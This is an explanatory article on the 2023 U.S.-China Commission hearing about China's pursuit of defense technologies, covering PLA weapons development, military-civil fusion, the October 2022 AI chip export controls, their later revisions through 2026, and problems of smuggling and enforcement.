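# The 2023 U.S.-China Commission hearing on defense technology, export controls and investment screening

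## The Commission, its April 2023 hearing and China's military technology

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission) is an advisory body of the U.S. Congress. Congress created it in October 2000 to investigate and report annually on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. In 2023 it had twelve commissioners and a research staff. It can hold hearings, commission research and recommend laws or administrative action. Because it cannot write or enforce regulations, its proposals take effect only if Congress or an executive agency acts on them.

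The Commission holds hearings to gather material for its annual report. On April 13, 2023, it held the fourth hearing of that year's cycle, on how China obtains technology for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and whether export controls and investment screening could slow this down. Witnesses submitted written testimony, spoke for about seven minutes each and then took questions. The record is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*, a section of the Commission's 2023 annual report, draws on the testimony, expert consultations and open-source research. Its recommendations to Congress include holding hearings on merging the two U.S. export licensing systems and having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, evaluate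 within 180 days whether the new semiconductor controls were working.

Ten witnesses appeared in three panels, according to the agenda in the Commission's *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). The morning began with a panel on China's goals and its system for developing weapons, which included Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California, San Diego; Christian Curriden of the RAND Corporation; and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security. The second panel covered specific technologies, with Kevin Pollpeter of the Center for Naval Analyses on missiles and space, Chad Ohlandt of RAND on aviation, Sarah Kirchberger of Kiel University on undersea warfare, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies on artificial intelligence. The afternoon panel, on policy tools, included Cordell Hull of the National Security Institute, Martijn Rasser of the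 data company Datenna, and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security.

No chip company or serving official testified, so the Commission did not hear firsthand from the firms that lose sales because of export controls or from the agency that handles the licenses. It heard a good deal from people who study export controls about what those controls should do.

### The legal terms

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. It usually works by requiring a license, the government's permission for a particular export. The State Department licenses weapons exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and enforces the rules on it.

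BIS also keeps the Entity List of organizations to which exports need a license. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS used such powers in October 2022, six months before the hearing, to impose controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

Investment has separate rules. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in the country for security risks. Under outbound investment screening, the government requires notice of, reviews or forbids Americans' investments in foreign companies. In April 2023, the United States had no general outbound screening system for China.

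### How China develops weapons

According to Cheung, China's present system for developing weapons matured only in the late 1990s, when the PLA began to treat armaments as equal in rank to staff work, logistics and political affairs. The system inherited much from Soviet central planning and still follows a twenty-year strategy, a ten-year outline and a series of five-year plans. Xi Jinping heads the group that oversees the most important strategic weapons. China set up the group after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

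Most of the fast progress since 2000 came from what Cheung calls absorption. Chinese institutes acquired foreign technology and know-how, learned how it worked, improved on it and built a Chinese version. Cheung said original innovation was now becoming more important than absorption. He attributed this partly to China's own economic and technical growth, and partly to its fear of being "strangled", the Chinese term for losing access to technology through export controls and sanctions. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, called for basic research to rise from about 6 percent to 8 percent of national research spending, compared with 17 percent in the United States in 2017. Cheung thought the defense sector had probably started this shift well before the civilian one, because Western sanctions had applied to it since the end of the 1980s.

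The shift affects what export controls can achieve, because losing access to foreign technology immediately hurts a country that copies it but matters less to one that invents its own. China in 2023 was somewhere between the two, and Cheung did not think the rest of the shift would be easy. He said the PLA is good at deciding what it needs for a known mission but less good at deciding what to invent. China also has trouble getting research into production. Chinese defense sources estimate that 10 to 15 percent of their research reaches production, compared with 60 to 70 percent in advanced industrial countries. Cheung called the figures questionable but agreed that the problem exists.

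Curriden said that a new Chinese weapon goes through five steps, much like an American one: a feasibility study, project design, full engineering development, testing by specialized PLA units, and production. This generally takes ten to fifteen years for a large platform such as a ship or an aircraft, though the Y-20 transport aircraft took about seventeen.

The main faults are in the PLA's relationship with its suppliers. For most large weapons, the PLA has only one possible lead contractor, a state-owned conglomerate whose chief executive holds a rank equivalent to vice minister. Contracts have tended to be vague. Most have traditionally followed a "cost-plus" model that guarantees the company a 5 percent profit on top of its costs, so it gains little by cutting them. The PLA stations officers in factories and institutes to monitor quality, but many are recent graduates with little technical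 training. The institutions they inspect have traditionally paid their salaries and often hired them after retirement. Xi's government has tried to reform pricing and contracts, but Curriden saw no interest in breaking up the monopolies.

Yet the weapons are often good, which Curriden attributed to patience. Chinese developers build a first version, and if it disappoints, as the Type 98 tank and Type 052 destroyer did, the PLA buys a few and waits for the next one. The American example has also made it easier to decide what to build. On fighter aircraft, Curriden said, the Chinese look at the American military and say "we'll have what he's having." Long-range missiles are the main exception. The PLA spent at least a quarter of a century on one clear problem, how to keep American ships out of the western Pacific, and produced missiles that no other military had.

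Curriden knew of no agency or institute that was systematically working out which foreign components Chinese weapons still depend on, or how hard each would be to replace. This may be his most important point for export controls. China may import some components only because they are cheaper than domestic ones, while losing others might stop a production line. A government that cannot tell which are which is choosing its controls partly by guesswork, at least as far as public sources show.

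### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and military research, industry and finance. Earlier governments had tried something similar, with modest results. Xi raised it to a national strategy and in 2017 became head of a new central commission to run it. Kania, whose testimony dealt mainly with this policy, described it as a response to a change in where new technology comes from. Commercial companies are often ahead of state arms manufacturers in drones, AI and robotics, and the PLA wants their technology.

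The methods are mostly incentives. The PLA has put procurement notices online so that new companies can bid, and it runs prize competitions in areas such as unmanned ground vehicles and image recognition. Its Agile Innovation Defense Unit looks for commercial products that can enter service quickly. The unit started in Shenzhen in 2017 and probably took its name from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Local governments have set up investment funds, one of which reportedly raised about 30 billion renminbi ($4.4 billion) in its first round. Kania warned that the announced sums do not necessarily match actual investment.

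Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of the country's private high-technology companies took part in defense projects as of 2019, mostly in supporting roles. Kania thought the share had grown since then, but she was relying on incomplete data. The party-state can force a company to hand over technology, but she doubted that coercion would work as a general method. She also thought the party was hurting its own cause by cracking down on successful technology companies to make the others obedient.

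Even partial military-civil fusion complicates export controls. A licensing officer has to judge who will receive an item and what they will do with it. This works tolerably well when military buyers are a known set of arsenals and institutes, but badly when a university laboratory with a civilian grant also has a naval partner, or a start-up sells the same software to a hospital and to the PLA. Even if the exporter and the buyer are both honest at the time of the sale, the item can be put to military use later, through a joint laboratory or a change of ownership, and people outside China may not see it happen.

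Changing company names make this worse. Kirchberger cited a leading Chinese underwater communications company that began in 1993 as Gansu Sanxing Petrochemical. It became China Electronics Guangtong in 2004, took its present name in 2018 and bought several more companies the next year. A foreign supplier checking its customer's name against a list would have had to track these changes, probably in Chinese-language sources.

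A government can add names to the Entity List, but it then has to keep track of companies that rename themselves. Or it can restrict a technology for every buyer in China, which closes that gap but, given the 2 percent estimate, also affects many companies with no known defense work. When commissioners asked about American venture capital in Chinese AI, Curriden said that restrictions have costs for American companies too, and that policymakers should ask how much each one helps. In its annual report, the Commission concluded that fusion called for a new focus on dual-use technology. It added that the existing multilateral control regimes mostly try to stop the spread of existing military technologies and do less to prevent the development of new ones.

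### Jet engines

Carolyn Bartholomew, the Commission's chairman, said in her opening statement at the hearing that export controls and other restrictions on technology transfer appeared to have held back some parts of PLA modernization. Her two examples were high-performance fighter engines and submarine propulsion.

Later that morning Commissioner Randall Schriver asked Ohlandt whether American policy had caused the engine problem and, if so, whether the government could repeat the success elsewhere. Ohlandt gave most of the credit to the manufacturers. Engine companies had been trying to steal from one another since the Second World War. Because patents make inventions public, the companies had learned to keep their methods as trade secrets instead. When Chinese companies arrived as partners in the 1980s and 1990s, the engine makers already expected partners to try to steal from them, so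 they entered joint ventures but kept the important knowledge to themselves. The defense they had built against their competitors shut China out "by accident".

Ohlandt gave this explanation in a spoken answer, without documents, and it does not rule out some contribution from government controls. His written testimony lists high-performance jet engines among the technologies that the United States should keep protecting. But it also says that China's new airliners, the ARJ21 and C919, fly on Western engines, which fits his explanation. Chinese industry could buy finished commercial engines and still not make competitive ones, which suggests that it lacked the manufacturing methods.

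Ohlandt thought governments could deliberately restrict technology, as the engine makers had done by habit. His example was the recent effort to bring Japan and the Netherlands into the controls on chipmaking. He said a country acting alone would fail, but the result could be the same if all the important suppliers joined. The comparison is weaker on incentives, because engine makers profited from guarding their secrets, whereas a chip equipment maker under export controls gives up sales it wants.

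The engine lead was also shrinking. Curriden noted that China had replaced many of its Russian military engines with domestic ones and might be close to solving its engine problem, although supply chain trouble was still delaying mass production in March 2023. He also described a strong Chinese effort to steal engine technology. Secrecy seems to have preserved the lead for decades, but it did not make it permanent.

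### Missiles and submarines

Heavy U.S. restrictions on missile and space technology did not stop China from advancing in both fields. A 1999 law stopped Chinese rockets from launching satellites with American components, and in 2011 Congress cut off most contact between NASA and China. By 2023 China had more than 500 working satellites, second only to the United States. It had also deployed the world's first anti-ship ballistic missile, the DF-21D, which has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers. China was ahead of the United States in hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

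One reason, Pollpeter said, was that Russia and Ukraine supplied technology and know-how that the United States would not. Russia alone cooperated with China on more than 100 space projects between 2001 and 2016. Chinese buyers also evaded American controls. He thought foreign help alone was not enough, and that it mattered that China also planned over decades, paid generously, hired younger engineers and put one person in charge of each program. He judged that American efforts had probably slowed the Chinese space program without stopping it. When Commissioner Reva Price asked the witnesses for their most important recommendations, Pollpeter said that even a major reform of export controls would probably not stop China from advancing in these fields.

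The Commission's annual report went further than Pollpeter, finding that tighter American controls were "unlikely to have an effect" on future Chinese innovation in missiles and space. But controls can affect a program without stopping it, and his testimony contains a small counterexample. Radiation-hardened chips, which survive conditions in orbit, often appear in American cases of illegal exports to China. Pollpeter suggested that a lack of good ones may be one reason Chinese spacecraft have had shorter working lives than American spacecraft. He still wanted the U.S. government to fund and organize its controls properly, alongside more basic research at home.

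Kirchberger's account of submarines fits poorly with the chairman's opening claim. China had at least 70 active submarines but still lagged in quieting and propulsion, and lack of access to foreign technology does not fully explain the lag. By her account, the most important transfers were legal. China built German MTU diesel engines under license for decades, and the Western arms embargo imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre did not interrupt this. In the 1980s it imported Swedish engine technology that lets a conventional submarine stay submerged for more than two weeks instead of two or three days, but it took until 2005 to develop a deployable system. Its sonars are based on American, French and Russian models.

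The submarine diesels show both the power and the limits of an export control. In 2017 China won a contract to sell a submarine to Thailand. Germany refused an export license for the engine, and the deal stalled in 2022. China offered its own diesel, the CHD620, but the Thai navy hesitated because apparently no submarine had ever used it. The deal was still unresolved at the time of the hearing. Germany could hold up a Chinese arms export by withholding technology that one German submarine designer called "relatively old" because China had long been able to buy the German engine and had only just developed a replacement. But the refusal also gave China a good reason to finish replacing the German engine.

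China's nuclear submarines depend more on Russian help. A Russian design bureau reportedly helped with the hull and quieting of China's Type 093 attack submarine, but Russia had so far been reluctant to share its best technology. Kirchberger worried that Russia's growing dependence on China since the invasion of Ukraine would weaken this reluctance. American license requirements cannot prevent that, and the Commission's annual report said Russian help could decisively affect how quickly China catches up.

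Kirchberger's own proposals were mostly about sharing knowledge, through a usable allied database of Chinese companies and their aliases and workshops to teach researchers and executives what to look out for. Much of the relevant science is ordinary oceanography. Data on salinity, temperature and the shape of the seafloor are used in climate research, but they also help submarines hide and navies find them. Schriver, who had worked in anti-submarine warfare, was less hopeful about educating companies and asked whether regulators knew enough to control the remaining chokepoints. Kirchberger said it was hard to name one because the field involved so many technologies, and many of them were already in China. She expected Chinese industry to solve many of its problems with small unmanned vehicles. Crewed submarines might take longer because quieting them, like making turbines, takes engineering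 experience that people cannot necessarily get from a book.

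## Military AI and the October 2022 chip controls

Gregory Allen testified about artificial intelligence, a field in which China was stronger than it was in jet engines. Chinese researchers were already winning prizes at the leading AI conferences. Their main weakness was the lack of a domestic supply of the most advanced chips. Allen had spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had visited China five times in 2018 and 2019 to meet officials, military researchers and executives. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the two countries were roughly evenly matched in AI. He thought the United States was ahead in research and China was ahead in getting its security services to use the results.

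### Military AI in China

Chinese military leaders expect a shift to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, steer weapons and advise commanders. They think AI will change war as much as mechanization or the later spread of computers and networks did. In its 2022 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said the PLA was interested in drone swarms, faster command decisions and more autonomous vehicles in the air and at sea.

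Allen's most vivid evidence was a 2018 speech by Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the arms manufacturer Norinco. Zeng said that on future battlegrounds "there will be no people fighting", and he predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Allen was in the audience and wrote down the interpreters' English. The published transcript omitted Zeng's whole appearance, and Allen thought government censors were probably the reason. But arms executives have reasons to talk up their products, so the speech is better evidence of ambition than of what the PLA had. The same caution applies to the drone maker Ziyan's advertising, which said that its armed Blowfish A2, sold to the United Arab Emirates, could carry out precision strikes autonomously.

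China's most important security use of AI was domestic surveillance, especially of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. iFlyTek supplied a system that identifies people by their voices, and SenseTime did similar work on facial recognition. The work gave both companies money, data and practice. Allen rated their research as equal to or better than that of American companies in the same fields.

The data is not much use for weapons, however. A machine-learning system has to learn from examples that resemble what it will meet in use, so millions of labeled faces do not help a missile recognize a ship. Armed forces also get few chances in peacetime to record an enemy's equipment at close range. Satellite images are an exception, which is why image analysis was among the most mature American military uses of AI. For missile targeting or drone navigation, Allen thought China might have no data advantage.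 The experience did carry over, because many Chinese officials now knew how to run a large AI program and many companies knew how to work for the state.

Allen acknowledged that outsiders can see little of China's military AI. China generally develops it in secret until it wants to deter someone or sell the product. Military newspapers and journals often print personal opinions, and they may exaggerate. His warning that China could overtake the United States in using military AI therefore relied heavily on what he knew of American slowness. He said that when he was at the Pentagon, even a finished system that met his needs exactly would have taken at least six months to a year to reach the troops. He also recalled that a Soviet physicist published key ideas behind stealth aircraft in 1962, but the United States fielded the aircraft. Some Chinese strategists hope for a similar "leapfrog",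 since the PLA has less old equipment to protect. The worry that China could overtake the United States this way is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the PLA has done so.

Allen also worried about accidents. A Chinese early-warning system could wrongly report an American surprise attack, and China might then start a war believing it was retaliating. During his time at the Pentagon, the United States twice tried to put AI risk on the agenda of defense talks, and the PLA refused both times. The second time, in 2021, Allen gave a presentation on American efforts to reduce the risk, but the Chinese side would not discuss it. He wanted the two militaries to talk directly because the PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government, so China's diplomats cannot speak for it with much authority.

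U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement created the regular exchange between the militaries that Allen had asked for.

### How the controls work

AI software has to run on chips somewhere. In September 2022, two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, had 95 percent of China's market for graphics processors, the chips on which developers train nearly all AI models. Switching suppliers is hard because developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and would have to rebuild much of what it gives them for free. Allen described the October 2022 controls as five connected restrictions:

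1. China cannot buy the most advanced AI chips.
2. Chinese companies cannot use American design software to develop their own versions.
3. Chinese factories cannot buy the American equipment they would need to make advanced chips.
4. Chinese equipment makers cannot buy the American components they would need to build that equipment themselves.
5. The United States works with its allies so that China cannot buy replacements from them.

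Each restriction closes an obvious way around another. For example, if the United States stopped selling chips but kept selling chipmaking equipment, China could make the chips at home.

BIS defined the restricted chips by performance. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) explains that the rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. A chip also had to exceed a limit on processing power, so a designer could avoid the rule by slowing the connections alone. Nvidia did this with its A800, whose connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Commissioner Michael Wessel complained about the redesign at the hearing. Cordell Hull,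 who had run BIS in 2019 and 2020, replied that a company that went below the government's threshold was obeying the rules.

For factories, the main threshold was the generation of chip they made. The industry labels generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The rule covered logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, and set separate limits for memory chips. Hull (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said the aim was to keep Chinese chipmakers two generations behind the leading edge. The threshold was stricter than that, since by his account 10 nanometers was already two generations behind in 2020, and a new generation arrives about every two years. A fixed threshold also leaves China further behind every year, as long as it holds.

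The foreign direct product rule makes the controls apply outside the United States. Suppose a company in Shanghai uses American software to design an AI chip above the threshold and wants a Taiwanese manufacturer to make it. Because the software is American, the company needs an American license just to send the design from China to Taiwan. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified this requirement by citing earlier chips that Chinese companies had designed and that ended up supporting the PLA. If the company sends the design without a license, the rules forbid anyone who receives it to do anything further with it, so the Taiwanese manufacturer would break American law by starting work.

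The finished chip also needs a license to go to China because the manufacturer makes it with American equipment, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Allen said that Taiwanese manufacturers therefore turned down such designs if the chips were for sale in China, even when the designer was European. The restriction works well as long as the manufacturer knows who its customer really is.

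The rule also requires Americans to get a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they cannot tell what the chips are for. BIS was more lenient toward foreign-owned factories in China, promising to consider equipment for them case by case if their owners had headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries.

### What the controls were for

Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked Allen whether the United States now aimed to slow China's development of AI. "Yes, that is now the explicit goal," Allen said. He called the controls a reversal of 25 years of American policy. Earlier controls were meant to slow China's progress, but these were the first he knew of that were also meant to reduce what China could already do, partly by shutting down certain advanced chip factories.

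The published rule is more guarded. BIS wrote that it wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips, and its development of AI and supercomputers, "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Its examples included nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and surveillance. Slowing civilian AI is not a stated goal, so "explicit" was too strong a word for the text. Allen was right about the likely effect, though, because the license requirement restricts the best chips for every buyer in China, which slows civilian AI as well. He thought this broad scope was appropriate because of military-civil fusion.

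The other witnesses described the aim differently. Hull stayed closest to the rule and talked about weapons and military modernization, although he also wanted to hold back China's chip industry. Martijn Rasser thought the government was trying to stop China from developing particular AI applications, limit its military supercomputing and frustrate its plans to build its own advanced chip industry. He saw this as a break with the older controls on particular weapons. Emily Kilcrease, whose account was furthest from the military purpose, said the United States was moving away from the distinction between commercial and military technology and trying to keep "as large a lead as possible" in whole fields.

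Judging the results of the controls depends on their aim. A good Chinese chatbot is a sign of failure if the aim was the largest possible lead in AI, but not if it was to keep the PLA from simulating nuclear explosions on American chips.

### Acting with allies or alone

All three witnesses on the policy panel wanted allies to join the controls, but Rasser and Hull disagreed about how to organize this. Four international groups already coordinated export controls, but Rasser said they were not designed for competition over technology. They also decide by consensus, and Russia belonged to three of them. Rasser wanted a new multilateral regime and an alliance of democracies with strong technology industries that would also cooperate on research and supply chains.

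Hull doubted that another consensus-based regime would work, because allies disagreed too much about China and some lacked the legal powers to impose similar controls. He preferred plurilateral controls, in which the few countries that dominate a technology agree among themselves. Kilcrease told the commission that India would be a test for any formal group. Leaving India out might make the group look illegitimate, but she thought it would be hard to design one that India would join.

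Hull said the United States should act alone only where its companies dominate, and he gave Huawei as an example. BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company on the Entity List in 2019, but suppliers could get around the listing by moving production out of the United States. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei with American software or equipment. Hull said American companies had more than 90 percent of the relevant equipment market, so the United States did not need other countries to agree to the change. Britain soon reversed its decision to allow Huawei into its 5G networks and cited the rule as a reason.

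The Huawei case also fits Hull's testimony to the Commission that export controls work for a limited time. Huawei had stockpiled chips and reportedly did not run out of its own advanced smartphone chips until late 2022. In August 2023 it released a phone with a new 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The control had seriously damaged Huawei for several years, but it had also given Chinese chipmakers a large customer.

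American companies did not dominate chipmaking equipment enough for the United States to repeat this in October 2022, since the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies were also major suppliers. By the time of the hearing, the Netherlands and Japan had announced their own controls, though neither country mentioned China and nobody had published an agreement. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September. The Dutch government tightened its controls again in 2024, when it took over the licensing of some older ASML machines. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

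Germany was slower to act, adding national controls on some quantum and semiconductor technologies in 2024. Allen had pointed out that German companies make the lasers and mirrors in ASML's machines, and that the German government had not yet acted. Dutch controls cover German parts inside ASML machines, but they do not stop German companies from selling parts directly to Chinese equipment makers.

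Events have mostly followed Hull's model, with a small group of suppliers acting through their own national laws. But Rasser's objection still applies. He said that acting first and asking for support afterward was "not a sustainable way of operating", and the United States has had to go back to the same allies each time it wanted stricter controls. His own proposal was also more flexible than it first sounded. Under questioning, he described a core group of countries that would bring in others issue by issue, which is fairly close to what Hull wanted.

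### The rules since 2023

In October 2023 BIS closed the gap that Nvidia had used. It stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and judged them by processing power instead, including processing power per unit of area. This brought the A800 and a newer chip, the H800, under the controls. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries. Nvidia then designed a third chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

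American policy on chip sales to China then changed direction more than once. Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The following month, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

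Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that BIS went on to approve licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that all four buyers the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

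The licenses date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Some chips later reached China. In *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, Betz (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in its latest quarter. The company then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-center revenue out of its next forecast.

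Rasser argued to the Commission that selling commodity goods to China keeps it dependent for longer, because Chinese companies that can buy good American products have less reason to develop their own. When Commissioner Jacob Helberg asked about sensitive technology, Rasser could not think of any that the United States should export. The H200 does not seem to be a commodity, and the original rule treated much weaker chips as a threat.

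### Chinese AI in late 2026

Allen said the controls aimed to deny China whatever would be the state of the art in five and ten years (2028 and 2033). He did not expect them to keep China from matching 2023 models such as GPT-4. Earlier in the session, he had called the controls a formidable barrier but "by no means an insurmountable" one.

The first of those dates is more than a year away, but the evidence from AI models so far is against a strong version of the claim. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 threshold. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, while Allen was hoping for a gap of years.

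The controls seem to have worked better on chips. SMIC got past the 14-nanometer threshold, but without ASML's most advanced machines, which makes production slower and more expensive. The license applications also suggest a shortage, since Chinese companies would be unlikely to want millions of American chips if they could easily buy equally good ones at home. However, some applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut the number.

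Both findings can be true, because a laboratory short of chips can still train a good model by using them more efficiently and learning from what others publish. Kilcrease had warned that export controls cannot practically restrict a model that anyone can download. The shortage may matter more when a company wants to run many experiments at once or serve hundreds of millions of users. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls, so being "some months behind" could mean that the policy failed or that it had modest success.

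The effect on the PLA is even less certain. Allen listed data, skilled people and steady funding as the main ingredients of military AI, and the controls directly affect only the computing power that the funding buys. A program that recognizes ships in drone footage does not need a data center full of H200 chips, but simulating weapons or training a very large model for commanders might. The year 2028 will not be a clean test of Allen's forecast either, because the United States began relaxing the controls in 2025, less than three years after imposing them.

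## Evasion of the chip controls and the capacity to enforce them

The license records show which chips BIS agreed to let Chinese companies buy, but other chips reached China without a license application. Gregory Allen told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that making a sale illegal does not make it impossible, as every street-corner drug dealer knows. He thought Washington argued too much about what to control and too little about whether anyone could enforce the controls, and correcting that was his main recommendation in April 2023.

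Allen expected the controls on chipmaking machines to be the easiest to enforce, because the machines are large and expensive and a buyer needs the manufacturer's help long after the sale. Chips are harder to control because they fit in a suitcase and work without further help from their maker. Buying American chips is also China's most direct route to better AI, since it doesn't require building a factory first. Allen said that China's evasion of the chip controls was the most flagrant and that it "too often succeeds."

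In its November 2023 annual report, the Commission described thousands of intermediaries smuggling advanced chips into China. Vendors in Huaqiangbei, an electronics market in Shenzhen, were selling Nvidia's banned A100 for $17,700, about $7,000 more than the recommended price. The markup suggests the controls had made the chips scarcer, but a buyer with enough money could still get one. The Commission thought smuggling on this scale would probably not last once the United States and its partners had refined their controls.

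Smugglers often rely on shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and hide the real buyer. Former officials told Allen's research team that the Russian and Chinese militaries can sometimes set one up in days. The U.S. government may take years to uncover it, if it ever does, and by then the chips are already in use.

A customer that hides the real buyer can deceive a chip manufacturer as well as an exporter. In 2024, researchers found that a chip in a Huawei AI processor matched one that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Allen later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million chips that ended up with Huawei.

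A company that expects a control can stockpile openly, because buying before the control takes effect is legal. Hull would have liked industry's advice on drafting new rules, but he did not want to warn companies about them, partly because Huawei had stockpiled. He said companies usually opposed a control outright and made useful suggestions only after BIS had published it.

### Gaps in the Entity List

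By Hull's count, the Entity List included 631 parties in China in early 2023, but it still missed most of the relevant companies. The Commission's annual report cites a study of 273 companies that supplied AI equipment to the PLA. Only 22 of them, or 8 percent, were on American export control or sanctions lists as of 2021.

Hull said BIS almost always listed companies for things they had already done, although its rules also allow it to list a company that poses a significant risk. BIS also lists subsidiaries one by one, with their addresses, so a listed company can change its name, move, or buy through a subsidiary that BIS has missed. The server maker Inspur was reportedly getting around its listing within weeks of being added in March 2023.

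Hull thought this system "gets the burden backwards." He wanted a listing to cover all of a company's subsidiaries automatically, so that an exporter hoping to supply a harmless one would have to make the case to the Commerce Department. His model was a Treasury Department sanctions rule that covers any company at least half owned by a sanctioned party, but he preferred no ownership threshold.

In September 2025, BIS adopted a version of this idea, extending its listings to affiliates at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule was in force for about six weeks. China announced broad controls on rare earth exports in October, and the two governments suspended both measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) moved the end of the American suspension from November 9, 2026, to January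 10, 2027.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. China made a matching concession by suspending its controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two governments are now bargaining over a rule that was meant to close a loophole. Because the end date is public, unlisted affiliates also know how long they have to stock up.

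The rule would miss some companies even if it were in force. Commissioner Bob Borochoff asked about variable interest entities, which a test based on ownership does not catch because one company controls another through contracts instead of shares. Hull said he knew of no "silver bullet" for the problem, partly because many of the companies involved register in Caribbean jurisdictions that reveal little about them. He suggested making exporters investigate their customers more thoroughly, as the United States had required banks to do after the September 11 attacks.

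But investigating customers in China was getting harder. Chinese authorities had just raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does such research. In a written answer a month after the hearing, Allen said Chinese web pages sometimes changed or disappeared after he or other researchers had cited them. If China made precise controls impossible, he argued, the United States should be willing to use imprecise ones, like the chip restrictions that apply to the whole country. But he thought BIS was using far too little of the public information still available.

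### Rented chips

A company can train an AI model on rented chips. Hull cited reports that state-backed computing centers in China had stockpiled Nvidia chips and were renting them to blacklisted companies. Martijn Rasser cited reports of Chinese companies using restricted A100 chips through cloud services. The October 2022 controls mainly covered the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could often rent computing power from a data center abroad without violating the controls.

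Rasser told the Commission that Congress should start with stronger "know-your-customer" rules, which make cloud providers check who is renting their computers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such checks for American providers. They would share some weaknesses with the checks on exporters, since a shell company can rent a chip as easily as it can buy one, and they would not affect a Chinese computing center that already has its chips.

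BIS issued a broader rule in November 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This puts more of the burden on the data center, wherever it is. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. Chip manufacturers will also find it harder to show that a product from an unapproved designer is not a restricted chip, which could help prevent another case like Sophgo's.

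The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, but does not explain why BIS, the agency in charge of export controls, did not write it. The rule took effect on November 19, so it is too early to know how well it works. Its effectiveness will depend largely on how BIS interprets "significant" and whether BIS can identify who is using thousands of chips in a foreign data center.

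### What BIS had to work with

Current and former BIS staff told Allen and his colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the main government databases for monitoring trade crashed routinely and could do only a fraction of what they needed. Analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Allen wanted software that could connect records automatically and flag, for example, that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe had the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. An analyst with a spreadsheet could find that match only if they thought to look for it.

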